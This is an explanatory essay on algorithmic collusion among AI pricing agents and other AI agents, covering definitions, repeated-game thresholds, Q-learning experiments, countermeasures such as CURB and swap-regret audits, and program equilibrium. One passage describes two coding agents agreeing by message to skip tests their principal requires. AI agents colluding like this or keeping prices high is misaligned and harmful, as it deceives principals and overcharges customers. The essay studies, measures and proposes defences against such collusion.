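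Suppose two firms that would otherwise both charge 1.47 buy the same pricing program, which charges 1.92 whatever the rival does. Both firms earn more and customers pay more, so the firms' agents are weakly collusive. They are not strongly collusive, because a firm that went back to 1.47 would earn even more. The two copies neither observe nor punish each other, and it is debatable whether they cooperate at all. Hammond and colleagues point out that a common cause can correlate two agents' decisions, but that this correlation is not enough to show that the agents are working together.

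Sivachandran and Paleja cite the US Department of Justice's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which alleged that the company's software helped landlords coordinate rent increases without explicitly agreeing to fix prices. If shared software lets its users' prices respond to one another, it may meet the conditions about communication or retaliation.

Now suppose two learning programs stop experimenting before either discovers that undercutting is profitable, so both keep charging 1.92. They can see each other's past prices but would not react to a price cut, so there is no retaliation. Profits are the same as with the shared program, so this is again weak but not strong collusion. It fails the causal condition of Rose and colleagues because the programs would charge the same price even if they could not see each other's. Their weaker version of the condition might count it as collusion, since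 each program observes its rival and then charges a high price. But it is doubtful that the programs are cooperating, since they have only failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

The third pair of agents works for one principal, who requires tests for every software change. One agent writes the code and the other reviews it. They agree by message to skip the tests once, and both earn a higher score for finishing early, while the principal gets worse software. This counts as weak collusion, as harmful action after communication, and as unwanted cooperation. It may also be strong collusion, depending on the rewards. If the reviewer could earn a bonus by reporting its partner, the arrangement would not be an equilibrium. If both agents' only reward were the principal's payoff, they could not gain while the principal lost, so even weak collusion would be impossible.

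Some definitions are designed for teams like this one. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measure collusion by regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best the team could have achieved by cooperating. An incompetent team also falls short, so regret alone does not show that some members have formed a coalition. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of its interactions with other agents. This definition covers the two rule-breakers, but it also covers an agent that another agent has tricked.

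Finally, suppose two agents honestly work together to improve a firm's product, and a competitor loses sales. Each agent gets 3 if they collaborate and 1 if they work separately. If only one tries to collaborate, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 1. Working together and working separately are both Nash equilibria, so the collaboration is strongly collusive relative to working separately. Yet most people would call it fair competition, and a commenter on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* says the same of a friend who helps improve a business plan. The retaliation definition excludes this case because neither agent needs a threat to keep collaborating. That definition could apply if each agent would rather shirk and worked only because the other would otherwise withdraw.

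| Case | Weak collusion | Strong collusion | Retaliation | Communication and harmful action | Unwanted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same program with a fixed high price | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Learners that explored too little | Yes | No | No | No, but possibly yes without the causal condition | Unclear |
| Teammates who break a rule once | Yes | Depends on their rewards | No | Yes | Yes |
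| Honest work that harms a competitor | Yes | Yes | No | No, if the outside party accepts the work | No, if those who deploy the agents want it |

### The definition a minimal model needs

To contradict the claim that agents cannot collude without instructions or communication, a model must show agents that keep prices high because of how they respond to each other. High prices alone are not enough, since people who make this claim do not deny that a badly trained program can charge too much, or that two firms can buy a program that always charges a high price.

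The retaliation definition fits this purpose best for repeated competition. Its equilibrium condition rules out high prices that a more competent agent would correct as mistakes, and its punishment paths exclude agents that merely happen to behave alike. The definition also leaves open whether the agents exchange messages, so a model can test whether collusion requires communication instead of assuming it.

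Weak collusion makes the contradiction easy to produce, because it only compares two joint policies and does not require that agents have any reason to adopt either. The Prisoner's Dilemma with a customer contains weak collusion because of its payoffs alone. Definitions based only on outcomes have a similar weakness. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) defines policies as collusive if they maximise the sellers' combined profit, and scores results from 0 for competitive to 1 for collusive. The score is a useful measure of how profitable the sellers' behaviour is, but two programs that always charge the single owner's price would score 1. "Unwanted cooperation" can describe so many bad joint results that defenders of the claim could fairly reply that they meant something narrower.

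A loose definition of collusion makes it harder to prove that collusion is impossible, but it also makes the result stronger. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that one broad class of learning agents does not collude in markets like the one in the pricing experiment, although some other learning agents can. More generally, agents in this class almost never end up playing strategies that can be eliminated by repeatedly removing dominated ones. Since the theorem is about what the agents play, it applies whether or not retaliation would have kept prices high.

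Even for a minimal model, the retaliation definition needs some leeway. The pricing programs' replies to each other were almost perfect on average, and dismissing a run because they fell slightly short would be pedantic. The definition also does not apply to games played only once. Strong collusion is the better test for those games, and for the claim that agents with different goals will not team up against another agent. Because honest collaboration can also pass that test, the modeller must explain why the victim's loss is a harm that the agents' task was supposed to avoid.

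## Repeated games: collusion kept up by the threat of retaliation

A threat of retaliation can keep prices high only if sellers care enough about their later profits. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) calculates how much they must care in the simplest pricing game.

The game has n sellers of an identical product, all with the same unit cost. Every customer buys from the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share the customers equally. In a single round, if the lowest price is above cost, some seller can always gain by slightly undercutting it, so in equilibrium the product sells at cost and nobody makes a profit.

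Now suppose the game never ends and every seller follows a grim trigger strategy: charge the monopoly price until someone charges less, then price at cost forever. Let π be the monopoly profit of the whole market in one round and δ the discount factor.

1. A seller who keeps to the high price gets π/n in every round. The discounted sum is π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals π/n ÷ (1 − δ).
2. A seller who undercuts by a tiny amount gets practically all of π once and nothing afterwards.
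3. Keeping to the high price pays at least as well if 1/n ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which rearranges to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. For example, if π is 100 and δ is 0.6, the high price is worth 50 ÷ 0.4 = 125 to each of two sellers, so neither will undercut to earn 100 once. With three sellers it is worth only about 83 to each, so collusion fails. The size of the market makes no difference, because π cancels out. Unequal shares raise the threshold, because the smallest seller has the most to gain by undercutting. If its share is s, the threshold is 1 − s, so a seller with a fifth of a two-seller market needs a discount factor of at least 0.8.

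The sellers must also be willing to carry out the threat. They are willing here because a seller whose rivals all price at cost can't make a profit at any price, so it loses nothing by pricing at cost too.

When products differ, undercutting doesn't win every customer, and sellers still make some profit after collusion breaks down. Let C be a seller's profit per round from colluding, D the most it can earn in a round by undercutting, and N its profit per round after the breakdown. By the same comparison, collusion can last if δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. In the pricing market of Calvano and colleagues, C is about 0.337, D about 0.412 and N about 0.223, so the threshold is about 0.4.

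### Undercutting that goes unnoticed

So far, the other sellers have retaliated one round after the undercut. If they take k rounds to notice, the seller who undercuts collects π in each of those rounds, which is worth π(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Continuing to collude is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ), so collusion is sustainable if δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. For two sellers, δ must be at least 2^(−1/k), which is about 0.79 when k is 3.

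| Sellers | Noticed after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

These thresholds are easy to meet when rounds are short. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the discount factor for one day is about 0.9997, which is high enough for more than 3,000 sellers to collude if each saw the others' prices daily. The economist Glenn Ellison (2022) tells his students that the model is numerically wrong because it implies that a hundred firms could collude perfectly even if they took a month to notice a price cut. He doesn't think that typically happens.

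He thinks the most important thing the model leaves out is probably the difficulty of knowing whether a rival has cheated. In his version of a model by Edward Green and Robert Porter, two sellers supply a customer who places no order in some rounds, and each seller sees only its own sales. A seller who sells nothing can't tell whether the customer stayed away or the rival secretly offered a discount. Perfect collusion is therefore impossible, however patient the sellers are. It would require both sellers to keep the price high through any run of rounds without sales, so neither would ever punish a secret discount.

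A short price war after every round without sales can still support partial collusion. Suppose the customer stays away one round in ten and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Pricing at cost for two rounds is then enough to deter undercutting, and the sellers earn about 84 per cent of what they would get by always charging the monopoly price. Price wars occur in this equilibrium even though no seller ever undercuts, so a price war does not prove that collusion has failed.

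Software reduces this difficulty where prices are public. Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon lets sellers look up any product's current and past prices with a simple query.

### The folk theorem

By the same argument, the sellers can sustain any price between cost and the monopoly price once δ reaches 1 − 1/n. This is a case of a much more general result, called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it.

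According to the folk theorem, any combination of average payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game if the players are patient enough, provided that some pattern of play could produce those payoffs and each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version in which all the threats are credible, with an extra technical condition for three or more players.

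In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting. Patient players can therefore sustain mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3. They can also sustain a lopsided pattern in which both cooperate in odd rounds, but A defects and B cooperates in even rounds. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B accepts this because refusing would lead to permanent mutual defection, which gives B only 1. Countless other patterns are also equilibria.

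So the theorem makes collusion possible, along with almost everything else. We can't use it to predict what a given pair of sellers will do unless we add an account of how they come to play one equilibrium rather than another. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory has no such account. Ellison remarks that the model in some ways makes the rest of his course on markets almost worthless, since a few firms could collude whatever else is true of their industry.

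### Programs that learned to retaliate

Calvano and colleagues provide the missing explanation of how players reach an equilibrium, at least for one kind of agent. They had programs learn and recorded the behavior the programs settled into.

The market had two sellers whose products were similar but not identical. Seller 1's share of all potential customers was

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

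where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy from neither. If both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.47, about 6 per cent of customers buy nothing. At the single owner's price of 1.92, about 27 per cent do.

The Q-learning programs remembered only the previous round's prices. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the programs' discount factor was 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.4. In this setting, the chance that a program picked a price at random fell from 100 per cent at the start to about 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and 2 per cent after a million. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and counted a session as settled once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

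Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, the average profit gain in this setting stayed between 70 and 90 per cent, so the gain of 85 per cent was not due to a lucky choice of parameters.

The researchers also tested whether the programs retaliate. After a session had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for one round, then let both programs go back to the strategies they had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round. The program that had made the first cut also charged a low price in that round, even though its rival's last price had been high, as if it had learned that its rival would retaliate. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut left the program worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit.

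After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next round before recovering. This pattern fits punishment and is hard to explain as prices simply drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance. Punishment was also harsher in settings where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76. Some researchers nevertheless suspect that high prices in Q-learning experiments are largely artefacts of the learning method.

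The programs never learned a grim trigger, a strategy that punishes any price cut permanently. With such a strategy, a random price cut during experimentation would have kept both programs at low prices from then on, so only strategies that return to high prices after a punishment could survive. In 92 per cent of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 possible situations. Their punishments were also milder than they could have been, since prices stayed well above the competitive level throughout. The programs very rarely played a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so at least some of their reactions to unusual prices were not the best available, although on average they lost less than 2 per cent of their payoff as a result.

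Adding sellers weakened collusion sooner than the simple theory predicts. In that theory, n sellers of an identical product can collude fully if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, so a discount factor of 0.95 allows up to 20 sellers. The learned profit gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. This is partly because more sellers make learning harder. The table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. When the researchers gave three programs more time to experiment, the gain rose to about 75 per cent. Collusion weakened most when one seller kept entering and leaving the market at random, which reduced the gain to below 60 per cent and made undercutting profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

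The biggest obstacle to applying the experiment to real markets is how long the programs take to learn. Depending on the settings, they needed between 400,000 and several million rounds to settle. At five minutes a round, the 850,000 rounds needed at mid-range settings would take about eight years. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But training in advance helps only partly. When programs that had learned with different partners played each other, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original time.

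### When one of the sellers is human

Calvano and colleagues wonder whether coordination was easier because all the programs in the experiment learned in the same way. Real markets also include people who set prices themselves. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) prove what can happen to the price when a person replaces one of the agents.

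The model is again the game with identical products, with N sellers, a cost of 0 and a highest price of 1. The sellers are AI agents whose strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. One seller then switches to a "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the prices its rivals charged. This switch is meant to represent a person using simple trial and error. The other sellers keep their old strategies, including their threats.

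If the agents threaten to price at 0 forever, the human soon undercuts them and the price collapses to 0. But a weaker threat is enough to deter the agents from undercutting one another. Suppose they all charge 1 and threaten to drop to 1/N. An agent that undercuts can then earn at most about 1/N per round afterwards, which is no more than its share of the collusive profit. If a human undercuts, the price falls only to about 1/N.

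More elaborate threats leave the price higher, but only up to a limit. Suppose the seller who becomes human was earning an average share, 1/N, in the equilibrium. No change of strategy could have raised its profit noticeably, so the human also earns at most about 1/N. A fixed price p would have earned p times the fraction of rounds in which all rivals charged more than p. The human is a no-regret seller and does at least as well, so that fraction can't exceed 1/(Np). Adding up this bound over all prices from 0 to 1 gives an average market price of at most (1 + ln N)/N.

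Collina and colleagues prove their theorem for any seller whose profit is no higher than the median, and the limit for such a seller has the same form up to a constant factor. They also construct an equilibrium in which the price after the switch is about (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred. A single human can therefore do a lot to restore competition in a large market, but the guarantee is weak in a market with two sellers, where collusion is easiest.

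If M human sellers use no-regret strategies, the price is at most about M/e^(M−1), whatever the remaining agents do. The bound falls from 0.74 with two humans to 0.41 with three and 0.09 with five.

The result for a single human has two exceptions. If the human replaces the most profitable seller, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. In the equilibrium that shows this, one seller charges slightly less than 1 and serves the whole market, while the others charge 1 because of the threats they make against one another. The price can also stay close to 1 if the agents adapt to the human by settling on a new equilibrium, because they no longer have to carry out threats designed to keep the replaced seller's profits low. Agents capable enough to recognise a human competitor might adapt in this way.

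The assumption that the agents play an equilibrium can be relaxed, since the proof only requires that each seller does at least as well with its agent as it would with a no-regret strategy. It is less clear whether people who set prices behave like no-regret learners. The theorems are also about identical products, so they don't directly show how a human price-setter would affect prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated.

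### Making retaliation unprofitable

Human sellers break collusion by undercutting their rivals despite the threat of retaliation. Sivachandran and Paleja instead try to stop pricing programs from learning to retaliate. Their method, CURB, relies on the fact that a program that retaliates must behave differently after a rival cuts its price than after a round without a cut.

They measure this difference by total variation distance, which is 0 if the program chooses each price with the same probability in both situations and 1 if it never chooses the same price in both. For two players, they prove that retaliation strong enough to sustain collusion requires a distance of at least

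(1 − δ) × Δ ÷ (highest payoff − lowest payoff),

where Δ is the discounted loss that the punishment inflicts. A threat that works therefore always leaves a measurable trace in the program's behaviour.

In each round, CURB penalizes the program by subtracting this distance times a constant λ from its reward. The main theorem is that if λ is large enough, no strategy that depends on punishment can be a resting point of the learning process. Competitive pricing remains a resting point and incurs no penalty, because a program that always charges the competitive price doesn't react to its rival.

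The theorem doesn't guarantee low prices, because two programs that both charge the monopoly price regardless of what the other does would also incur no penalty. To steer the programs away from this outcome, CURB also feeds them made-up experiences, five every 100 rounds, in which undercutting brings no retaliation.

Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB in the market of Calvano and colleagues. The profit gain was 88 per cent without intervention and less than 1 per cent with CURB, at both λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. Average prices fell from about 1.82 to 1.47. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the made-up experiences alone had almost no effect. With three sellers, where the proofs don't apply, λ = 0.5 was enough to bring the gain close to zero.

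The theorem cannot fully explain these results. It requires λ to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, divided by a number no greater than 1. With profits scaled as in the experiment, that gap is about 1 in this market, so the penalties that worked were well below the level the theorem requires. There is also no guarantee for the made-up experiences, which the method evidently needs.

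The penalty can also discourage ordinary competition. When products differ, a seller that isn't trying to punish its rival should still lower its price when the rival does, and the penalty applies to this response too. CURB removes nearly all of the extra profit from collusion, so sellers would have little reason to install it voluntarily. A regulator or a marketplace would probably have to require it.

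## High prices without threats

CURB targets retaliation, and a regulator could do so more bluntly by banning pricing programs that punish rivals. US law has tried for more than a century to keep prices fair by banning secret deals between sellers (Quanta Magazine, *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, 2025). A ban on threats would extend this approach to programs that make no deals. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues can imagine such a law (*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, 2024). A program commits its owner to certain responses, so deploying one that punishes price cuts could count as announcing a threat.

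Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that high prices can arise without threats or mistakes. In their model, two sellers keep prices near the monopoly level although neither program is built to punish price cuts and neither seller could earn noticeably more with a different program. Many economists hold roughly the opposite view, that only threats or mistakes keep prices high. They reason that a seller with no threat to deter it from undercutting passes up profit by keeping its price high, and that a competent seller would notice. The ban would work if threats and mistakes were the only possible causes of high prices.

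### Regret

The model uses a family of learning methods that Collina and colleagues used to represent a human seller. A seller's regret is the extra profit that the best single price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged:

regret = profit from the best fixed price − profit actually earned

Suppose production is free, the customer buys from the cheaper seller, and the rival charges 60, 60, 30 and 90 cents in four rounds. A seller who charges 40, 70, 20 and 50 cents earns 40 + 0 + 20 + 50 = 110 cents. At a constant 59 cents, the seller would have sold in every round but the third and earned 177 cents, the most possible with a fixed price. The seller's regret is the difference, 67 cents, or about 17 cents a round.

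A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the rival does. One example is multiplicative weights, which does nothing that looks like a threat. It gives each price a weight, picks prices at random in proportion to their weights, and after every round raises the weights of the prices that would have earned more.

### The seller that moves second

One seller deploys a no-regret algorithm and leaves it to run. The second seller then looks for the most profitable prices to set against it. Production costs nothing, and in each round one customer buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to $1. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the sale equally. With prices in whole cents, the competitive price is 1 or 2 cents.

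Suppose the second seller picks a random price from 1 to 100 cents in every round, regardless of what the first seller does. The first seller's algorithm then learns how well each of its own prices does on average.

| First seller's price | Share of sales | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 90.5% | 9.1 cents |
| 25 cents | 75.5% | 18.9 cents |
| 50 cents | 50.5% | 25.3 cents |
| 75 cents | 25.5% | 19.1 cents |
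| 90 cents | 10.5% | 9.5 cents |

The algorithm settles on 50 cents, its most profitable price. The second seller makes the sale when its random price is lower, and earns an average of 12.5 cents a round. The customer pays nearly 38 cents on average, about 19 times the higher of the two competitive prices.

Prices stay high because the second seller is so often expensive. The first seller therefore earns more by charging 50 cents and selling half the time than by charging 1 cent and selling nearly always. The first seller's high price in turn lets the second seller make sales at 20, 30 or 40 cents.

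The second seller can do better with a different random pattern, in which it charges more than p cents with a probability of about 36/p, for every p between 36 and 98. The first seller then earns about 36 cents a round at any price in this range, because p × 36/p = 36. Slightly raising the second seller's chance of charging 99 cents makes 98 cents the first seller's best price. The second seller charges more than 98 cents in 37 per cent of rounds and loses the customer in those. In the other rounds it sells at an average of about 58 cents, so it also earns about 36 cents a round. The customer now pays about 73 cents on average.

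Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best fixed pattern for up to 200 price steps and found that as the steps get finer, the average price approaches 2/e, or about 74 per cent of the monopoly price. They have not proved that figure in general. They did prove that if one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the steps, and both sellers share the gain. The fraction in the proof is tiny, guaranteeing the second seller only about 1 per cent of the monopoly price. A similar theorem holds when the more expensive seller keeps some customers, provided customers are sensitive enough to price.

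If the first seller uses a stricter type of no-regret algorithm, the two programs also form an approximate Nash equilibrium. The second seller can't do noticeably better with any program, even one that reacts to its rival. The first seller can't do noticeably better either, because the best reply to a fixed pattern of prices is the price its algorithm learns to charge. This holds even if the sellers choose their programs at the same time.

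Arguably, there is still a threat. If the second seller charged 97 cents in every round, it would win every customer at first, but the first seller's algorithm would soon lower its own price. That prospect deters the second seller from undercutting, much as a price war would. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues claim only that neither algorithm explicitly encodes a threat, and they need the word "explicitly". But the first seller lowers its price because a lower price earns more against the new competition, so a regulator who banned that reaction would be banning competition.

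### Where competition returns

Prices can be high even if neither seller has any regret. Suppose two sellers always charge the same price as each other and repeat the sequence $1, 50 cents, 25 cents, 25 cents. Each earns $1 per cycle from its half of the sales. If one seller had instead charged a constant 99 cents, it would have earned 99 cents per cycle. It would have earned 98 cents at a constant 49 cents, and 96 cents at a constant 24 cents. Neither seller could have earned more than $1 with any fixed price, so neither has any regret, although the average price is 50 cents.

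Each seller would still have earned more by undercutting in the right rounds. If it had charged 99 cents whenever it charged $1, it would have earned 99 cents in those rounds instead of 50. Swap regret measures such missed gains. For each price the seller used, it counts how much more the seller would have earned by switching to another price in every round where it used that one. A no-swap-regret algorithm, the stricter type mentioned above, keeps the total of these gains small relative to the number of rounds.

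*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes swap regret as a test for collusion. It proves that if both sellers' swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the average price converges to the competitive price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) explains that ordinary regret is too lenient a test because both sellers can pass it while prices stay high, even without outside information to help them coordinate.

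Many common no-regret algorithms lead to competitive prices anyway. Multiplicative weights, for example, rarely uses a price that would have done clearly worse than another against the rival's past prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if both sellers use algorithms with this property, prices become competitive in the market with identical products. The theorem gives little information about how soon this happens, because its upper bound on the number of rounds grows like k^(3k), where k is the number of possible prices. For 20 prices, that factor is about 10^78.

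An audit based on swap regret would flag the second seller in the no-threat equilibrium. It earned about 36 cents a round, but in hindsight, with the first seller charging 98 cents, it could have earned 97. It had good reason not to charge 97 cents all the time, since the first seller would have adapted, but regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed. A Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs accounts for the rival's reactions, so a seller can have high regret and still be using its best available program.

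### Programs that learn too little

Some simulated collusion may only reflect poor learning. *Learning to Charge More* reports a distinction between "genuine" collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain high prices, and "spurious" collusion, in which the programs have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) describes a simulated market in which only spurious collusion was possible. Two programs sold identical products with a unit cost of 2, and customers would pay up to 10. The programs had no memory of past prices and gave no weight to future profit, so they could neither punish a price cut nor be deterred by the threat of punishment. Each program kept an estimate of the profit from each of 100 prices and always charged the price with the highest estimate. All the estimates started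 above the monopoly profit, so whenever a program tried a new price, it earned less than estimated and lowered that estimate, which led it to try one price after another.

The researchers changed only the rule for updating these estimates. Under asynchronous updating, a program revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged. If it charges $7 and its rival charges $8, it learns only what $7 earned. Under synchronous updating, it also calculates what $6 and every other price would have earned. A third version updates asynchronously but also uses the fact that demand falls as price rises. The table gives the prices after 100 runs of each version.

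| Updating rule | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 |
| All prices, with exact profits | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Using only the fact that demand slopes down | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

Synchronous programs reached the competitive prices of 2.03 and 2.13 in about 105 rounds, while asynchronous programs took up to 4,600 rounds to settle on far higher prices.

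Programs can get stuck at a high price because they stop trying others. Suppose both charge 8, so each earns half of 8 − 2, or 3. Either program could earn nearly 6 by charging slightly less. But it may have tried that lower price when its rival was charging even less, sold nothing, and lowered its estimate of what the price earns. If its estimates for all other prices are now below 3, it never tries them again. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) explains the effect theoretically. In a version with two prices, synchronous programs always move towards a single resting point at the low price, while asynchronous programs can also come to rest in a second region.

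More experimentation can lower prices, but its effect probably depends on the amount of experimentation and on the market. In a longer study, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes added random experiments and continued them for twice as long as the original programs had taken to settle. Prices fell only somewhat. Building in the fact that demand falls as price rises was easier and worked much better. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, however, cites simulations in which Q-learning with enough experimentation did not collude at all. Adding competitors also helped, and with five sellers the asynchronous programs showed little tendency to settle above the competitive price.

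These results bear on the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, because its programs also updated only their estimate for the price they had charged. Asker and colleagues then gave their programs a memory of the last round's prices and made them value future profit. With these changes, synchronous programs also charged more than the competitive price, though significantly less than asynchronous ones. The researchers compared these runs with runs without memory and concluded that a significant part of the price increase could not be due to punishment. So the retaliation that Calvano and colleagues observed may explain only some of the high prices.

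Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, reached a similar diagnosis in a different market, where programs used batteries to buy and sell electricity. The programs were told only to maximise profit on the basis of past market prices and payoffs, and they quickly began to act as if they were colluding. Abada and Lambin attribute this to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms. They suggest that a regulator could restore good outcomes by requiring decentralised learning or intervening while the programs learn. In *Collusion by mistake* (2024), they and Nikolay Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, which suggests that better algorithms could sometimes lower prices.

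Ordinary business methods can also lead to high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that estimate demand from past sales using an inaccurate model, then charge the price that looks most profitable. Even when the firms experiment independently, their prices come to move together, which drives them up. When rivals' prices rise together, each firm loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone, so customers can seem less sensitive to price than they are.

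### Choosing among trained programs

If high prices come from poor learning, an owner with a choice of programs might be expected to pick something better. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, examine that choice. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs in the market of Calvano and colleagues, without limiting the training time. From the resulting 1,000 policies, they selected three groups:

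- "Less colluding" policies earned little extra profit with their training partners.
- "Colluding" policies earned a lot with their partners, but an opponent that knew the policy could exploit them.
- "Robust colluding" policies did well even against an opponent playing its best reply, since that reply was to collude.

Each player in the study chooses a group of policies and a learning rate, which determines how fast the policy adapts. Players can also choose an untrained policy, which makes ten options in total. The researchers then draw a policy from each player's group and let the two compete for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. They exclude pairs that trained together. The average profits from all the pairings form the payoff table of a new game, in which the moves are the ten options, and the researchers look for its Nash equilibria.

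The study's collusion index is the same measure that the earlier experiment called profit gain, with 0 for the competitive profit and 100 per cent for the monopoly profit. When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, the index was about 70 per cent in an equilibrium where both chose a colluding policy with fast learning, and about 50 per cent in another that mixed colluding and robust colluding policies. Prices therefore stayed high even when sellers chose their programs sensibly, at least among these ten options. A program outside the list might still have done better against the equilibrium policies.

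The result depended on the sellers' costs. Collusion declined when both costs fell to 0.8, probably because the incentive to undercut grew. It did not persist when one seller had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8; in that case, the lower-cost seller did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues found an index of about 76 per cent with an even larger cost difference, but their two programs had the same design and learned together.

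Luo and colleagues also report no evidence of credible threats among the pairs of trained policies, and suggest that realistic collusion may not rely on them. A threat is credible if carrying it out is in the interest of the player who made it. The policies could still have retaliated. An opponent's best reply to a robust colluding policy is to keep its price high, whereas if the policy ignored price cuts, the opponent would do better by undercutting it. These policies must therefore make undercutting costly, even if a perfectly rational seller would not follow through on the punishment. The finding fits the earlier experiment, in which programs visibly punished price cuts but very rarely played a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The study's language-model agents mostly resembled a grim trigger.

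### Whether to call it collusion

None of these programs agreed to anything or needed an intention to harm customers. Someone who claims that collusion requires an instruction or communication could still deny that the outcome is collusion, and would be right about the asynchronous programs of Asker and colleagues. When one of those programs is undercut, it lowers its estimate for its current price and eventually tries another, but it cannot punish its rival. Neither program has found its best price, and Abada and Lambin's phrase "seeming collusion" describes such cases well.

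The no-threat equilibrium is harder to dismiss. Both sellers earn more than under competition, the customer pays more, and neither seller can gain by changing its program, so it meets the definition of strong collusion with competitive pricing as the baseline. It doesn't fit the retaliation definition, which requires separate punishment paths. The first seller also isn't cooperating in any ordinary sense, since it would run the same algorithm against any rival. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to expand to cover such cases. It seems clearer to say they refuted the view that high prices require threats or mistakes, and to leave open whether the two sellers colluded.

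The programs' owners may also have intent. A firm has an intention that its program lacks if it picks a trained program because the program keeps prices high, or if it randomises its prices because it has worked out how its rival's algorithm will respond. A court could look for evidence of that choice even if the program's code contained no threat.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* treats collusion as a special case of anti-competitive algorithmic pricing, and cites the argument that high prices harm customers regardless of the policy or learning method that produced them. A swap-regret audit suits the broader category because it doesn't depend on finding an agreement or a threat. It would flag the asynchronous programs stuck at a price of 8, which earned 3 a round when a slightly lower price would have earned nearly 6. However, a regulator must estimate what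 a seller would have earned at prices it never charged, which requires information about the seller's costs and customers.

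## Agents that know each other's code

The pricing programs' only information about each other was past prices. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has no past moves to react to, and mutual defection is its only equilibrium. Mutual defection is no longer the only equilibrium if the agents are programs that can read each other's code before they act.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds that use open-source AI systems, perhaps because donors demanded it. Each fund has $10,000 left to give away. Both value work against climate change at 2 units per dollar, whichever fund pays for it, but each values cleaner streets in its own town at 3 units per dollar. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units of value. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000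 and the other gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but each AI system can read the other's code to see how it will decide.

### Programs that recognise a copy

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such situations using a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other program's code as input and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player could get more by submitting a different program.

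The simplest program that achieves cooperation is CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The table shows the outcomes if players can also submit CooperateBot, which always cooperates, or DefectBot, which always defects. The payoffs are the same as before (5, 3, 1 and 0).

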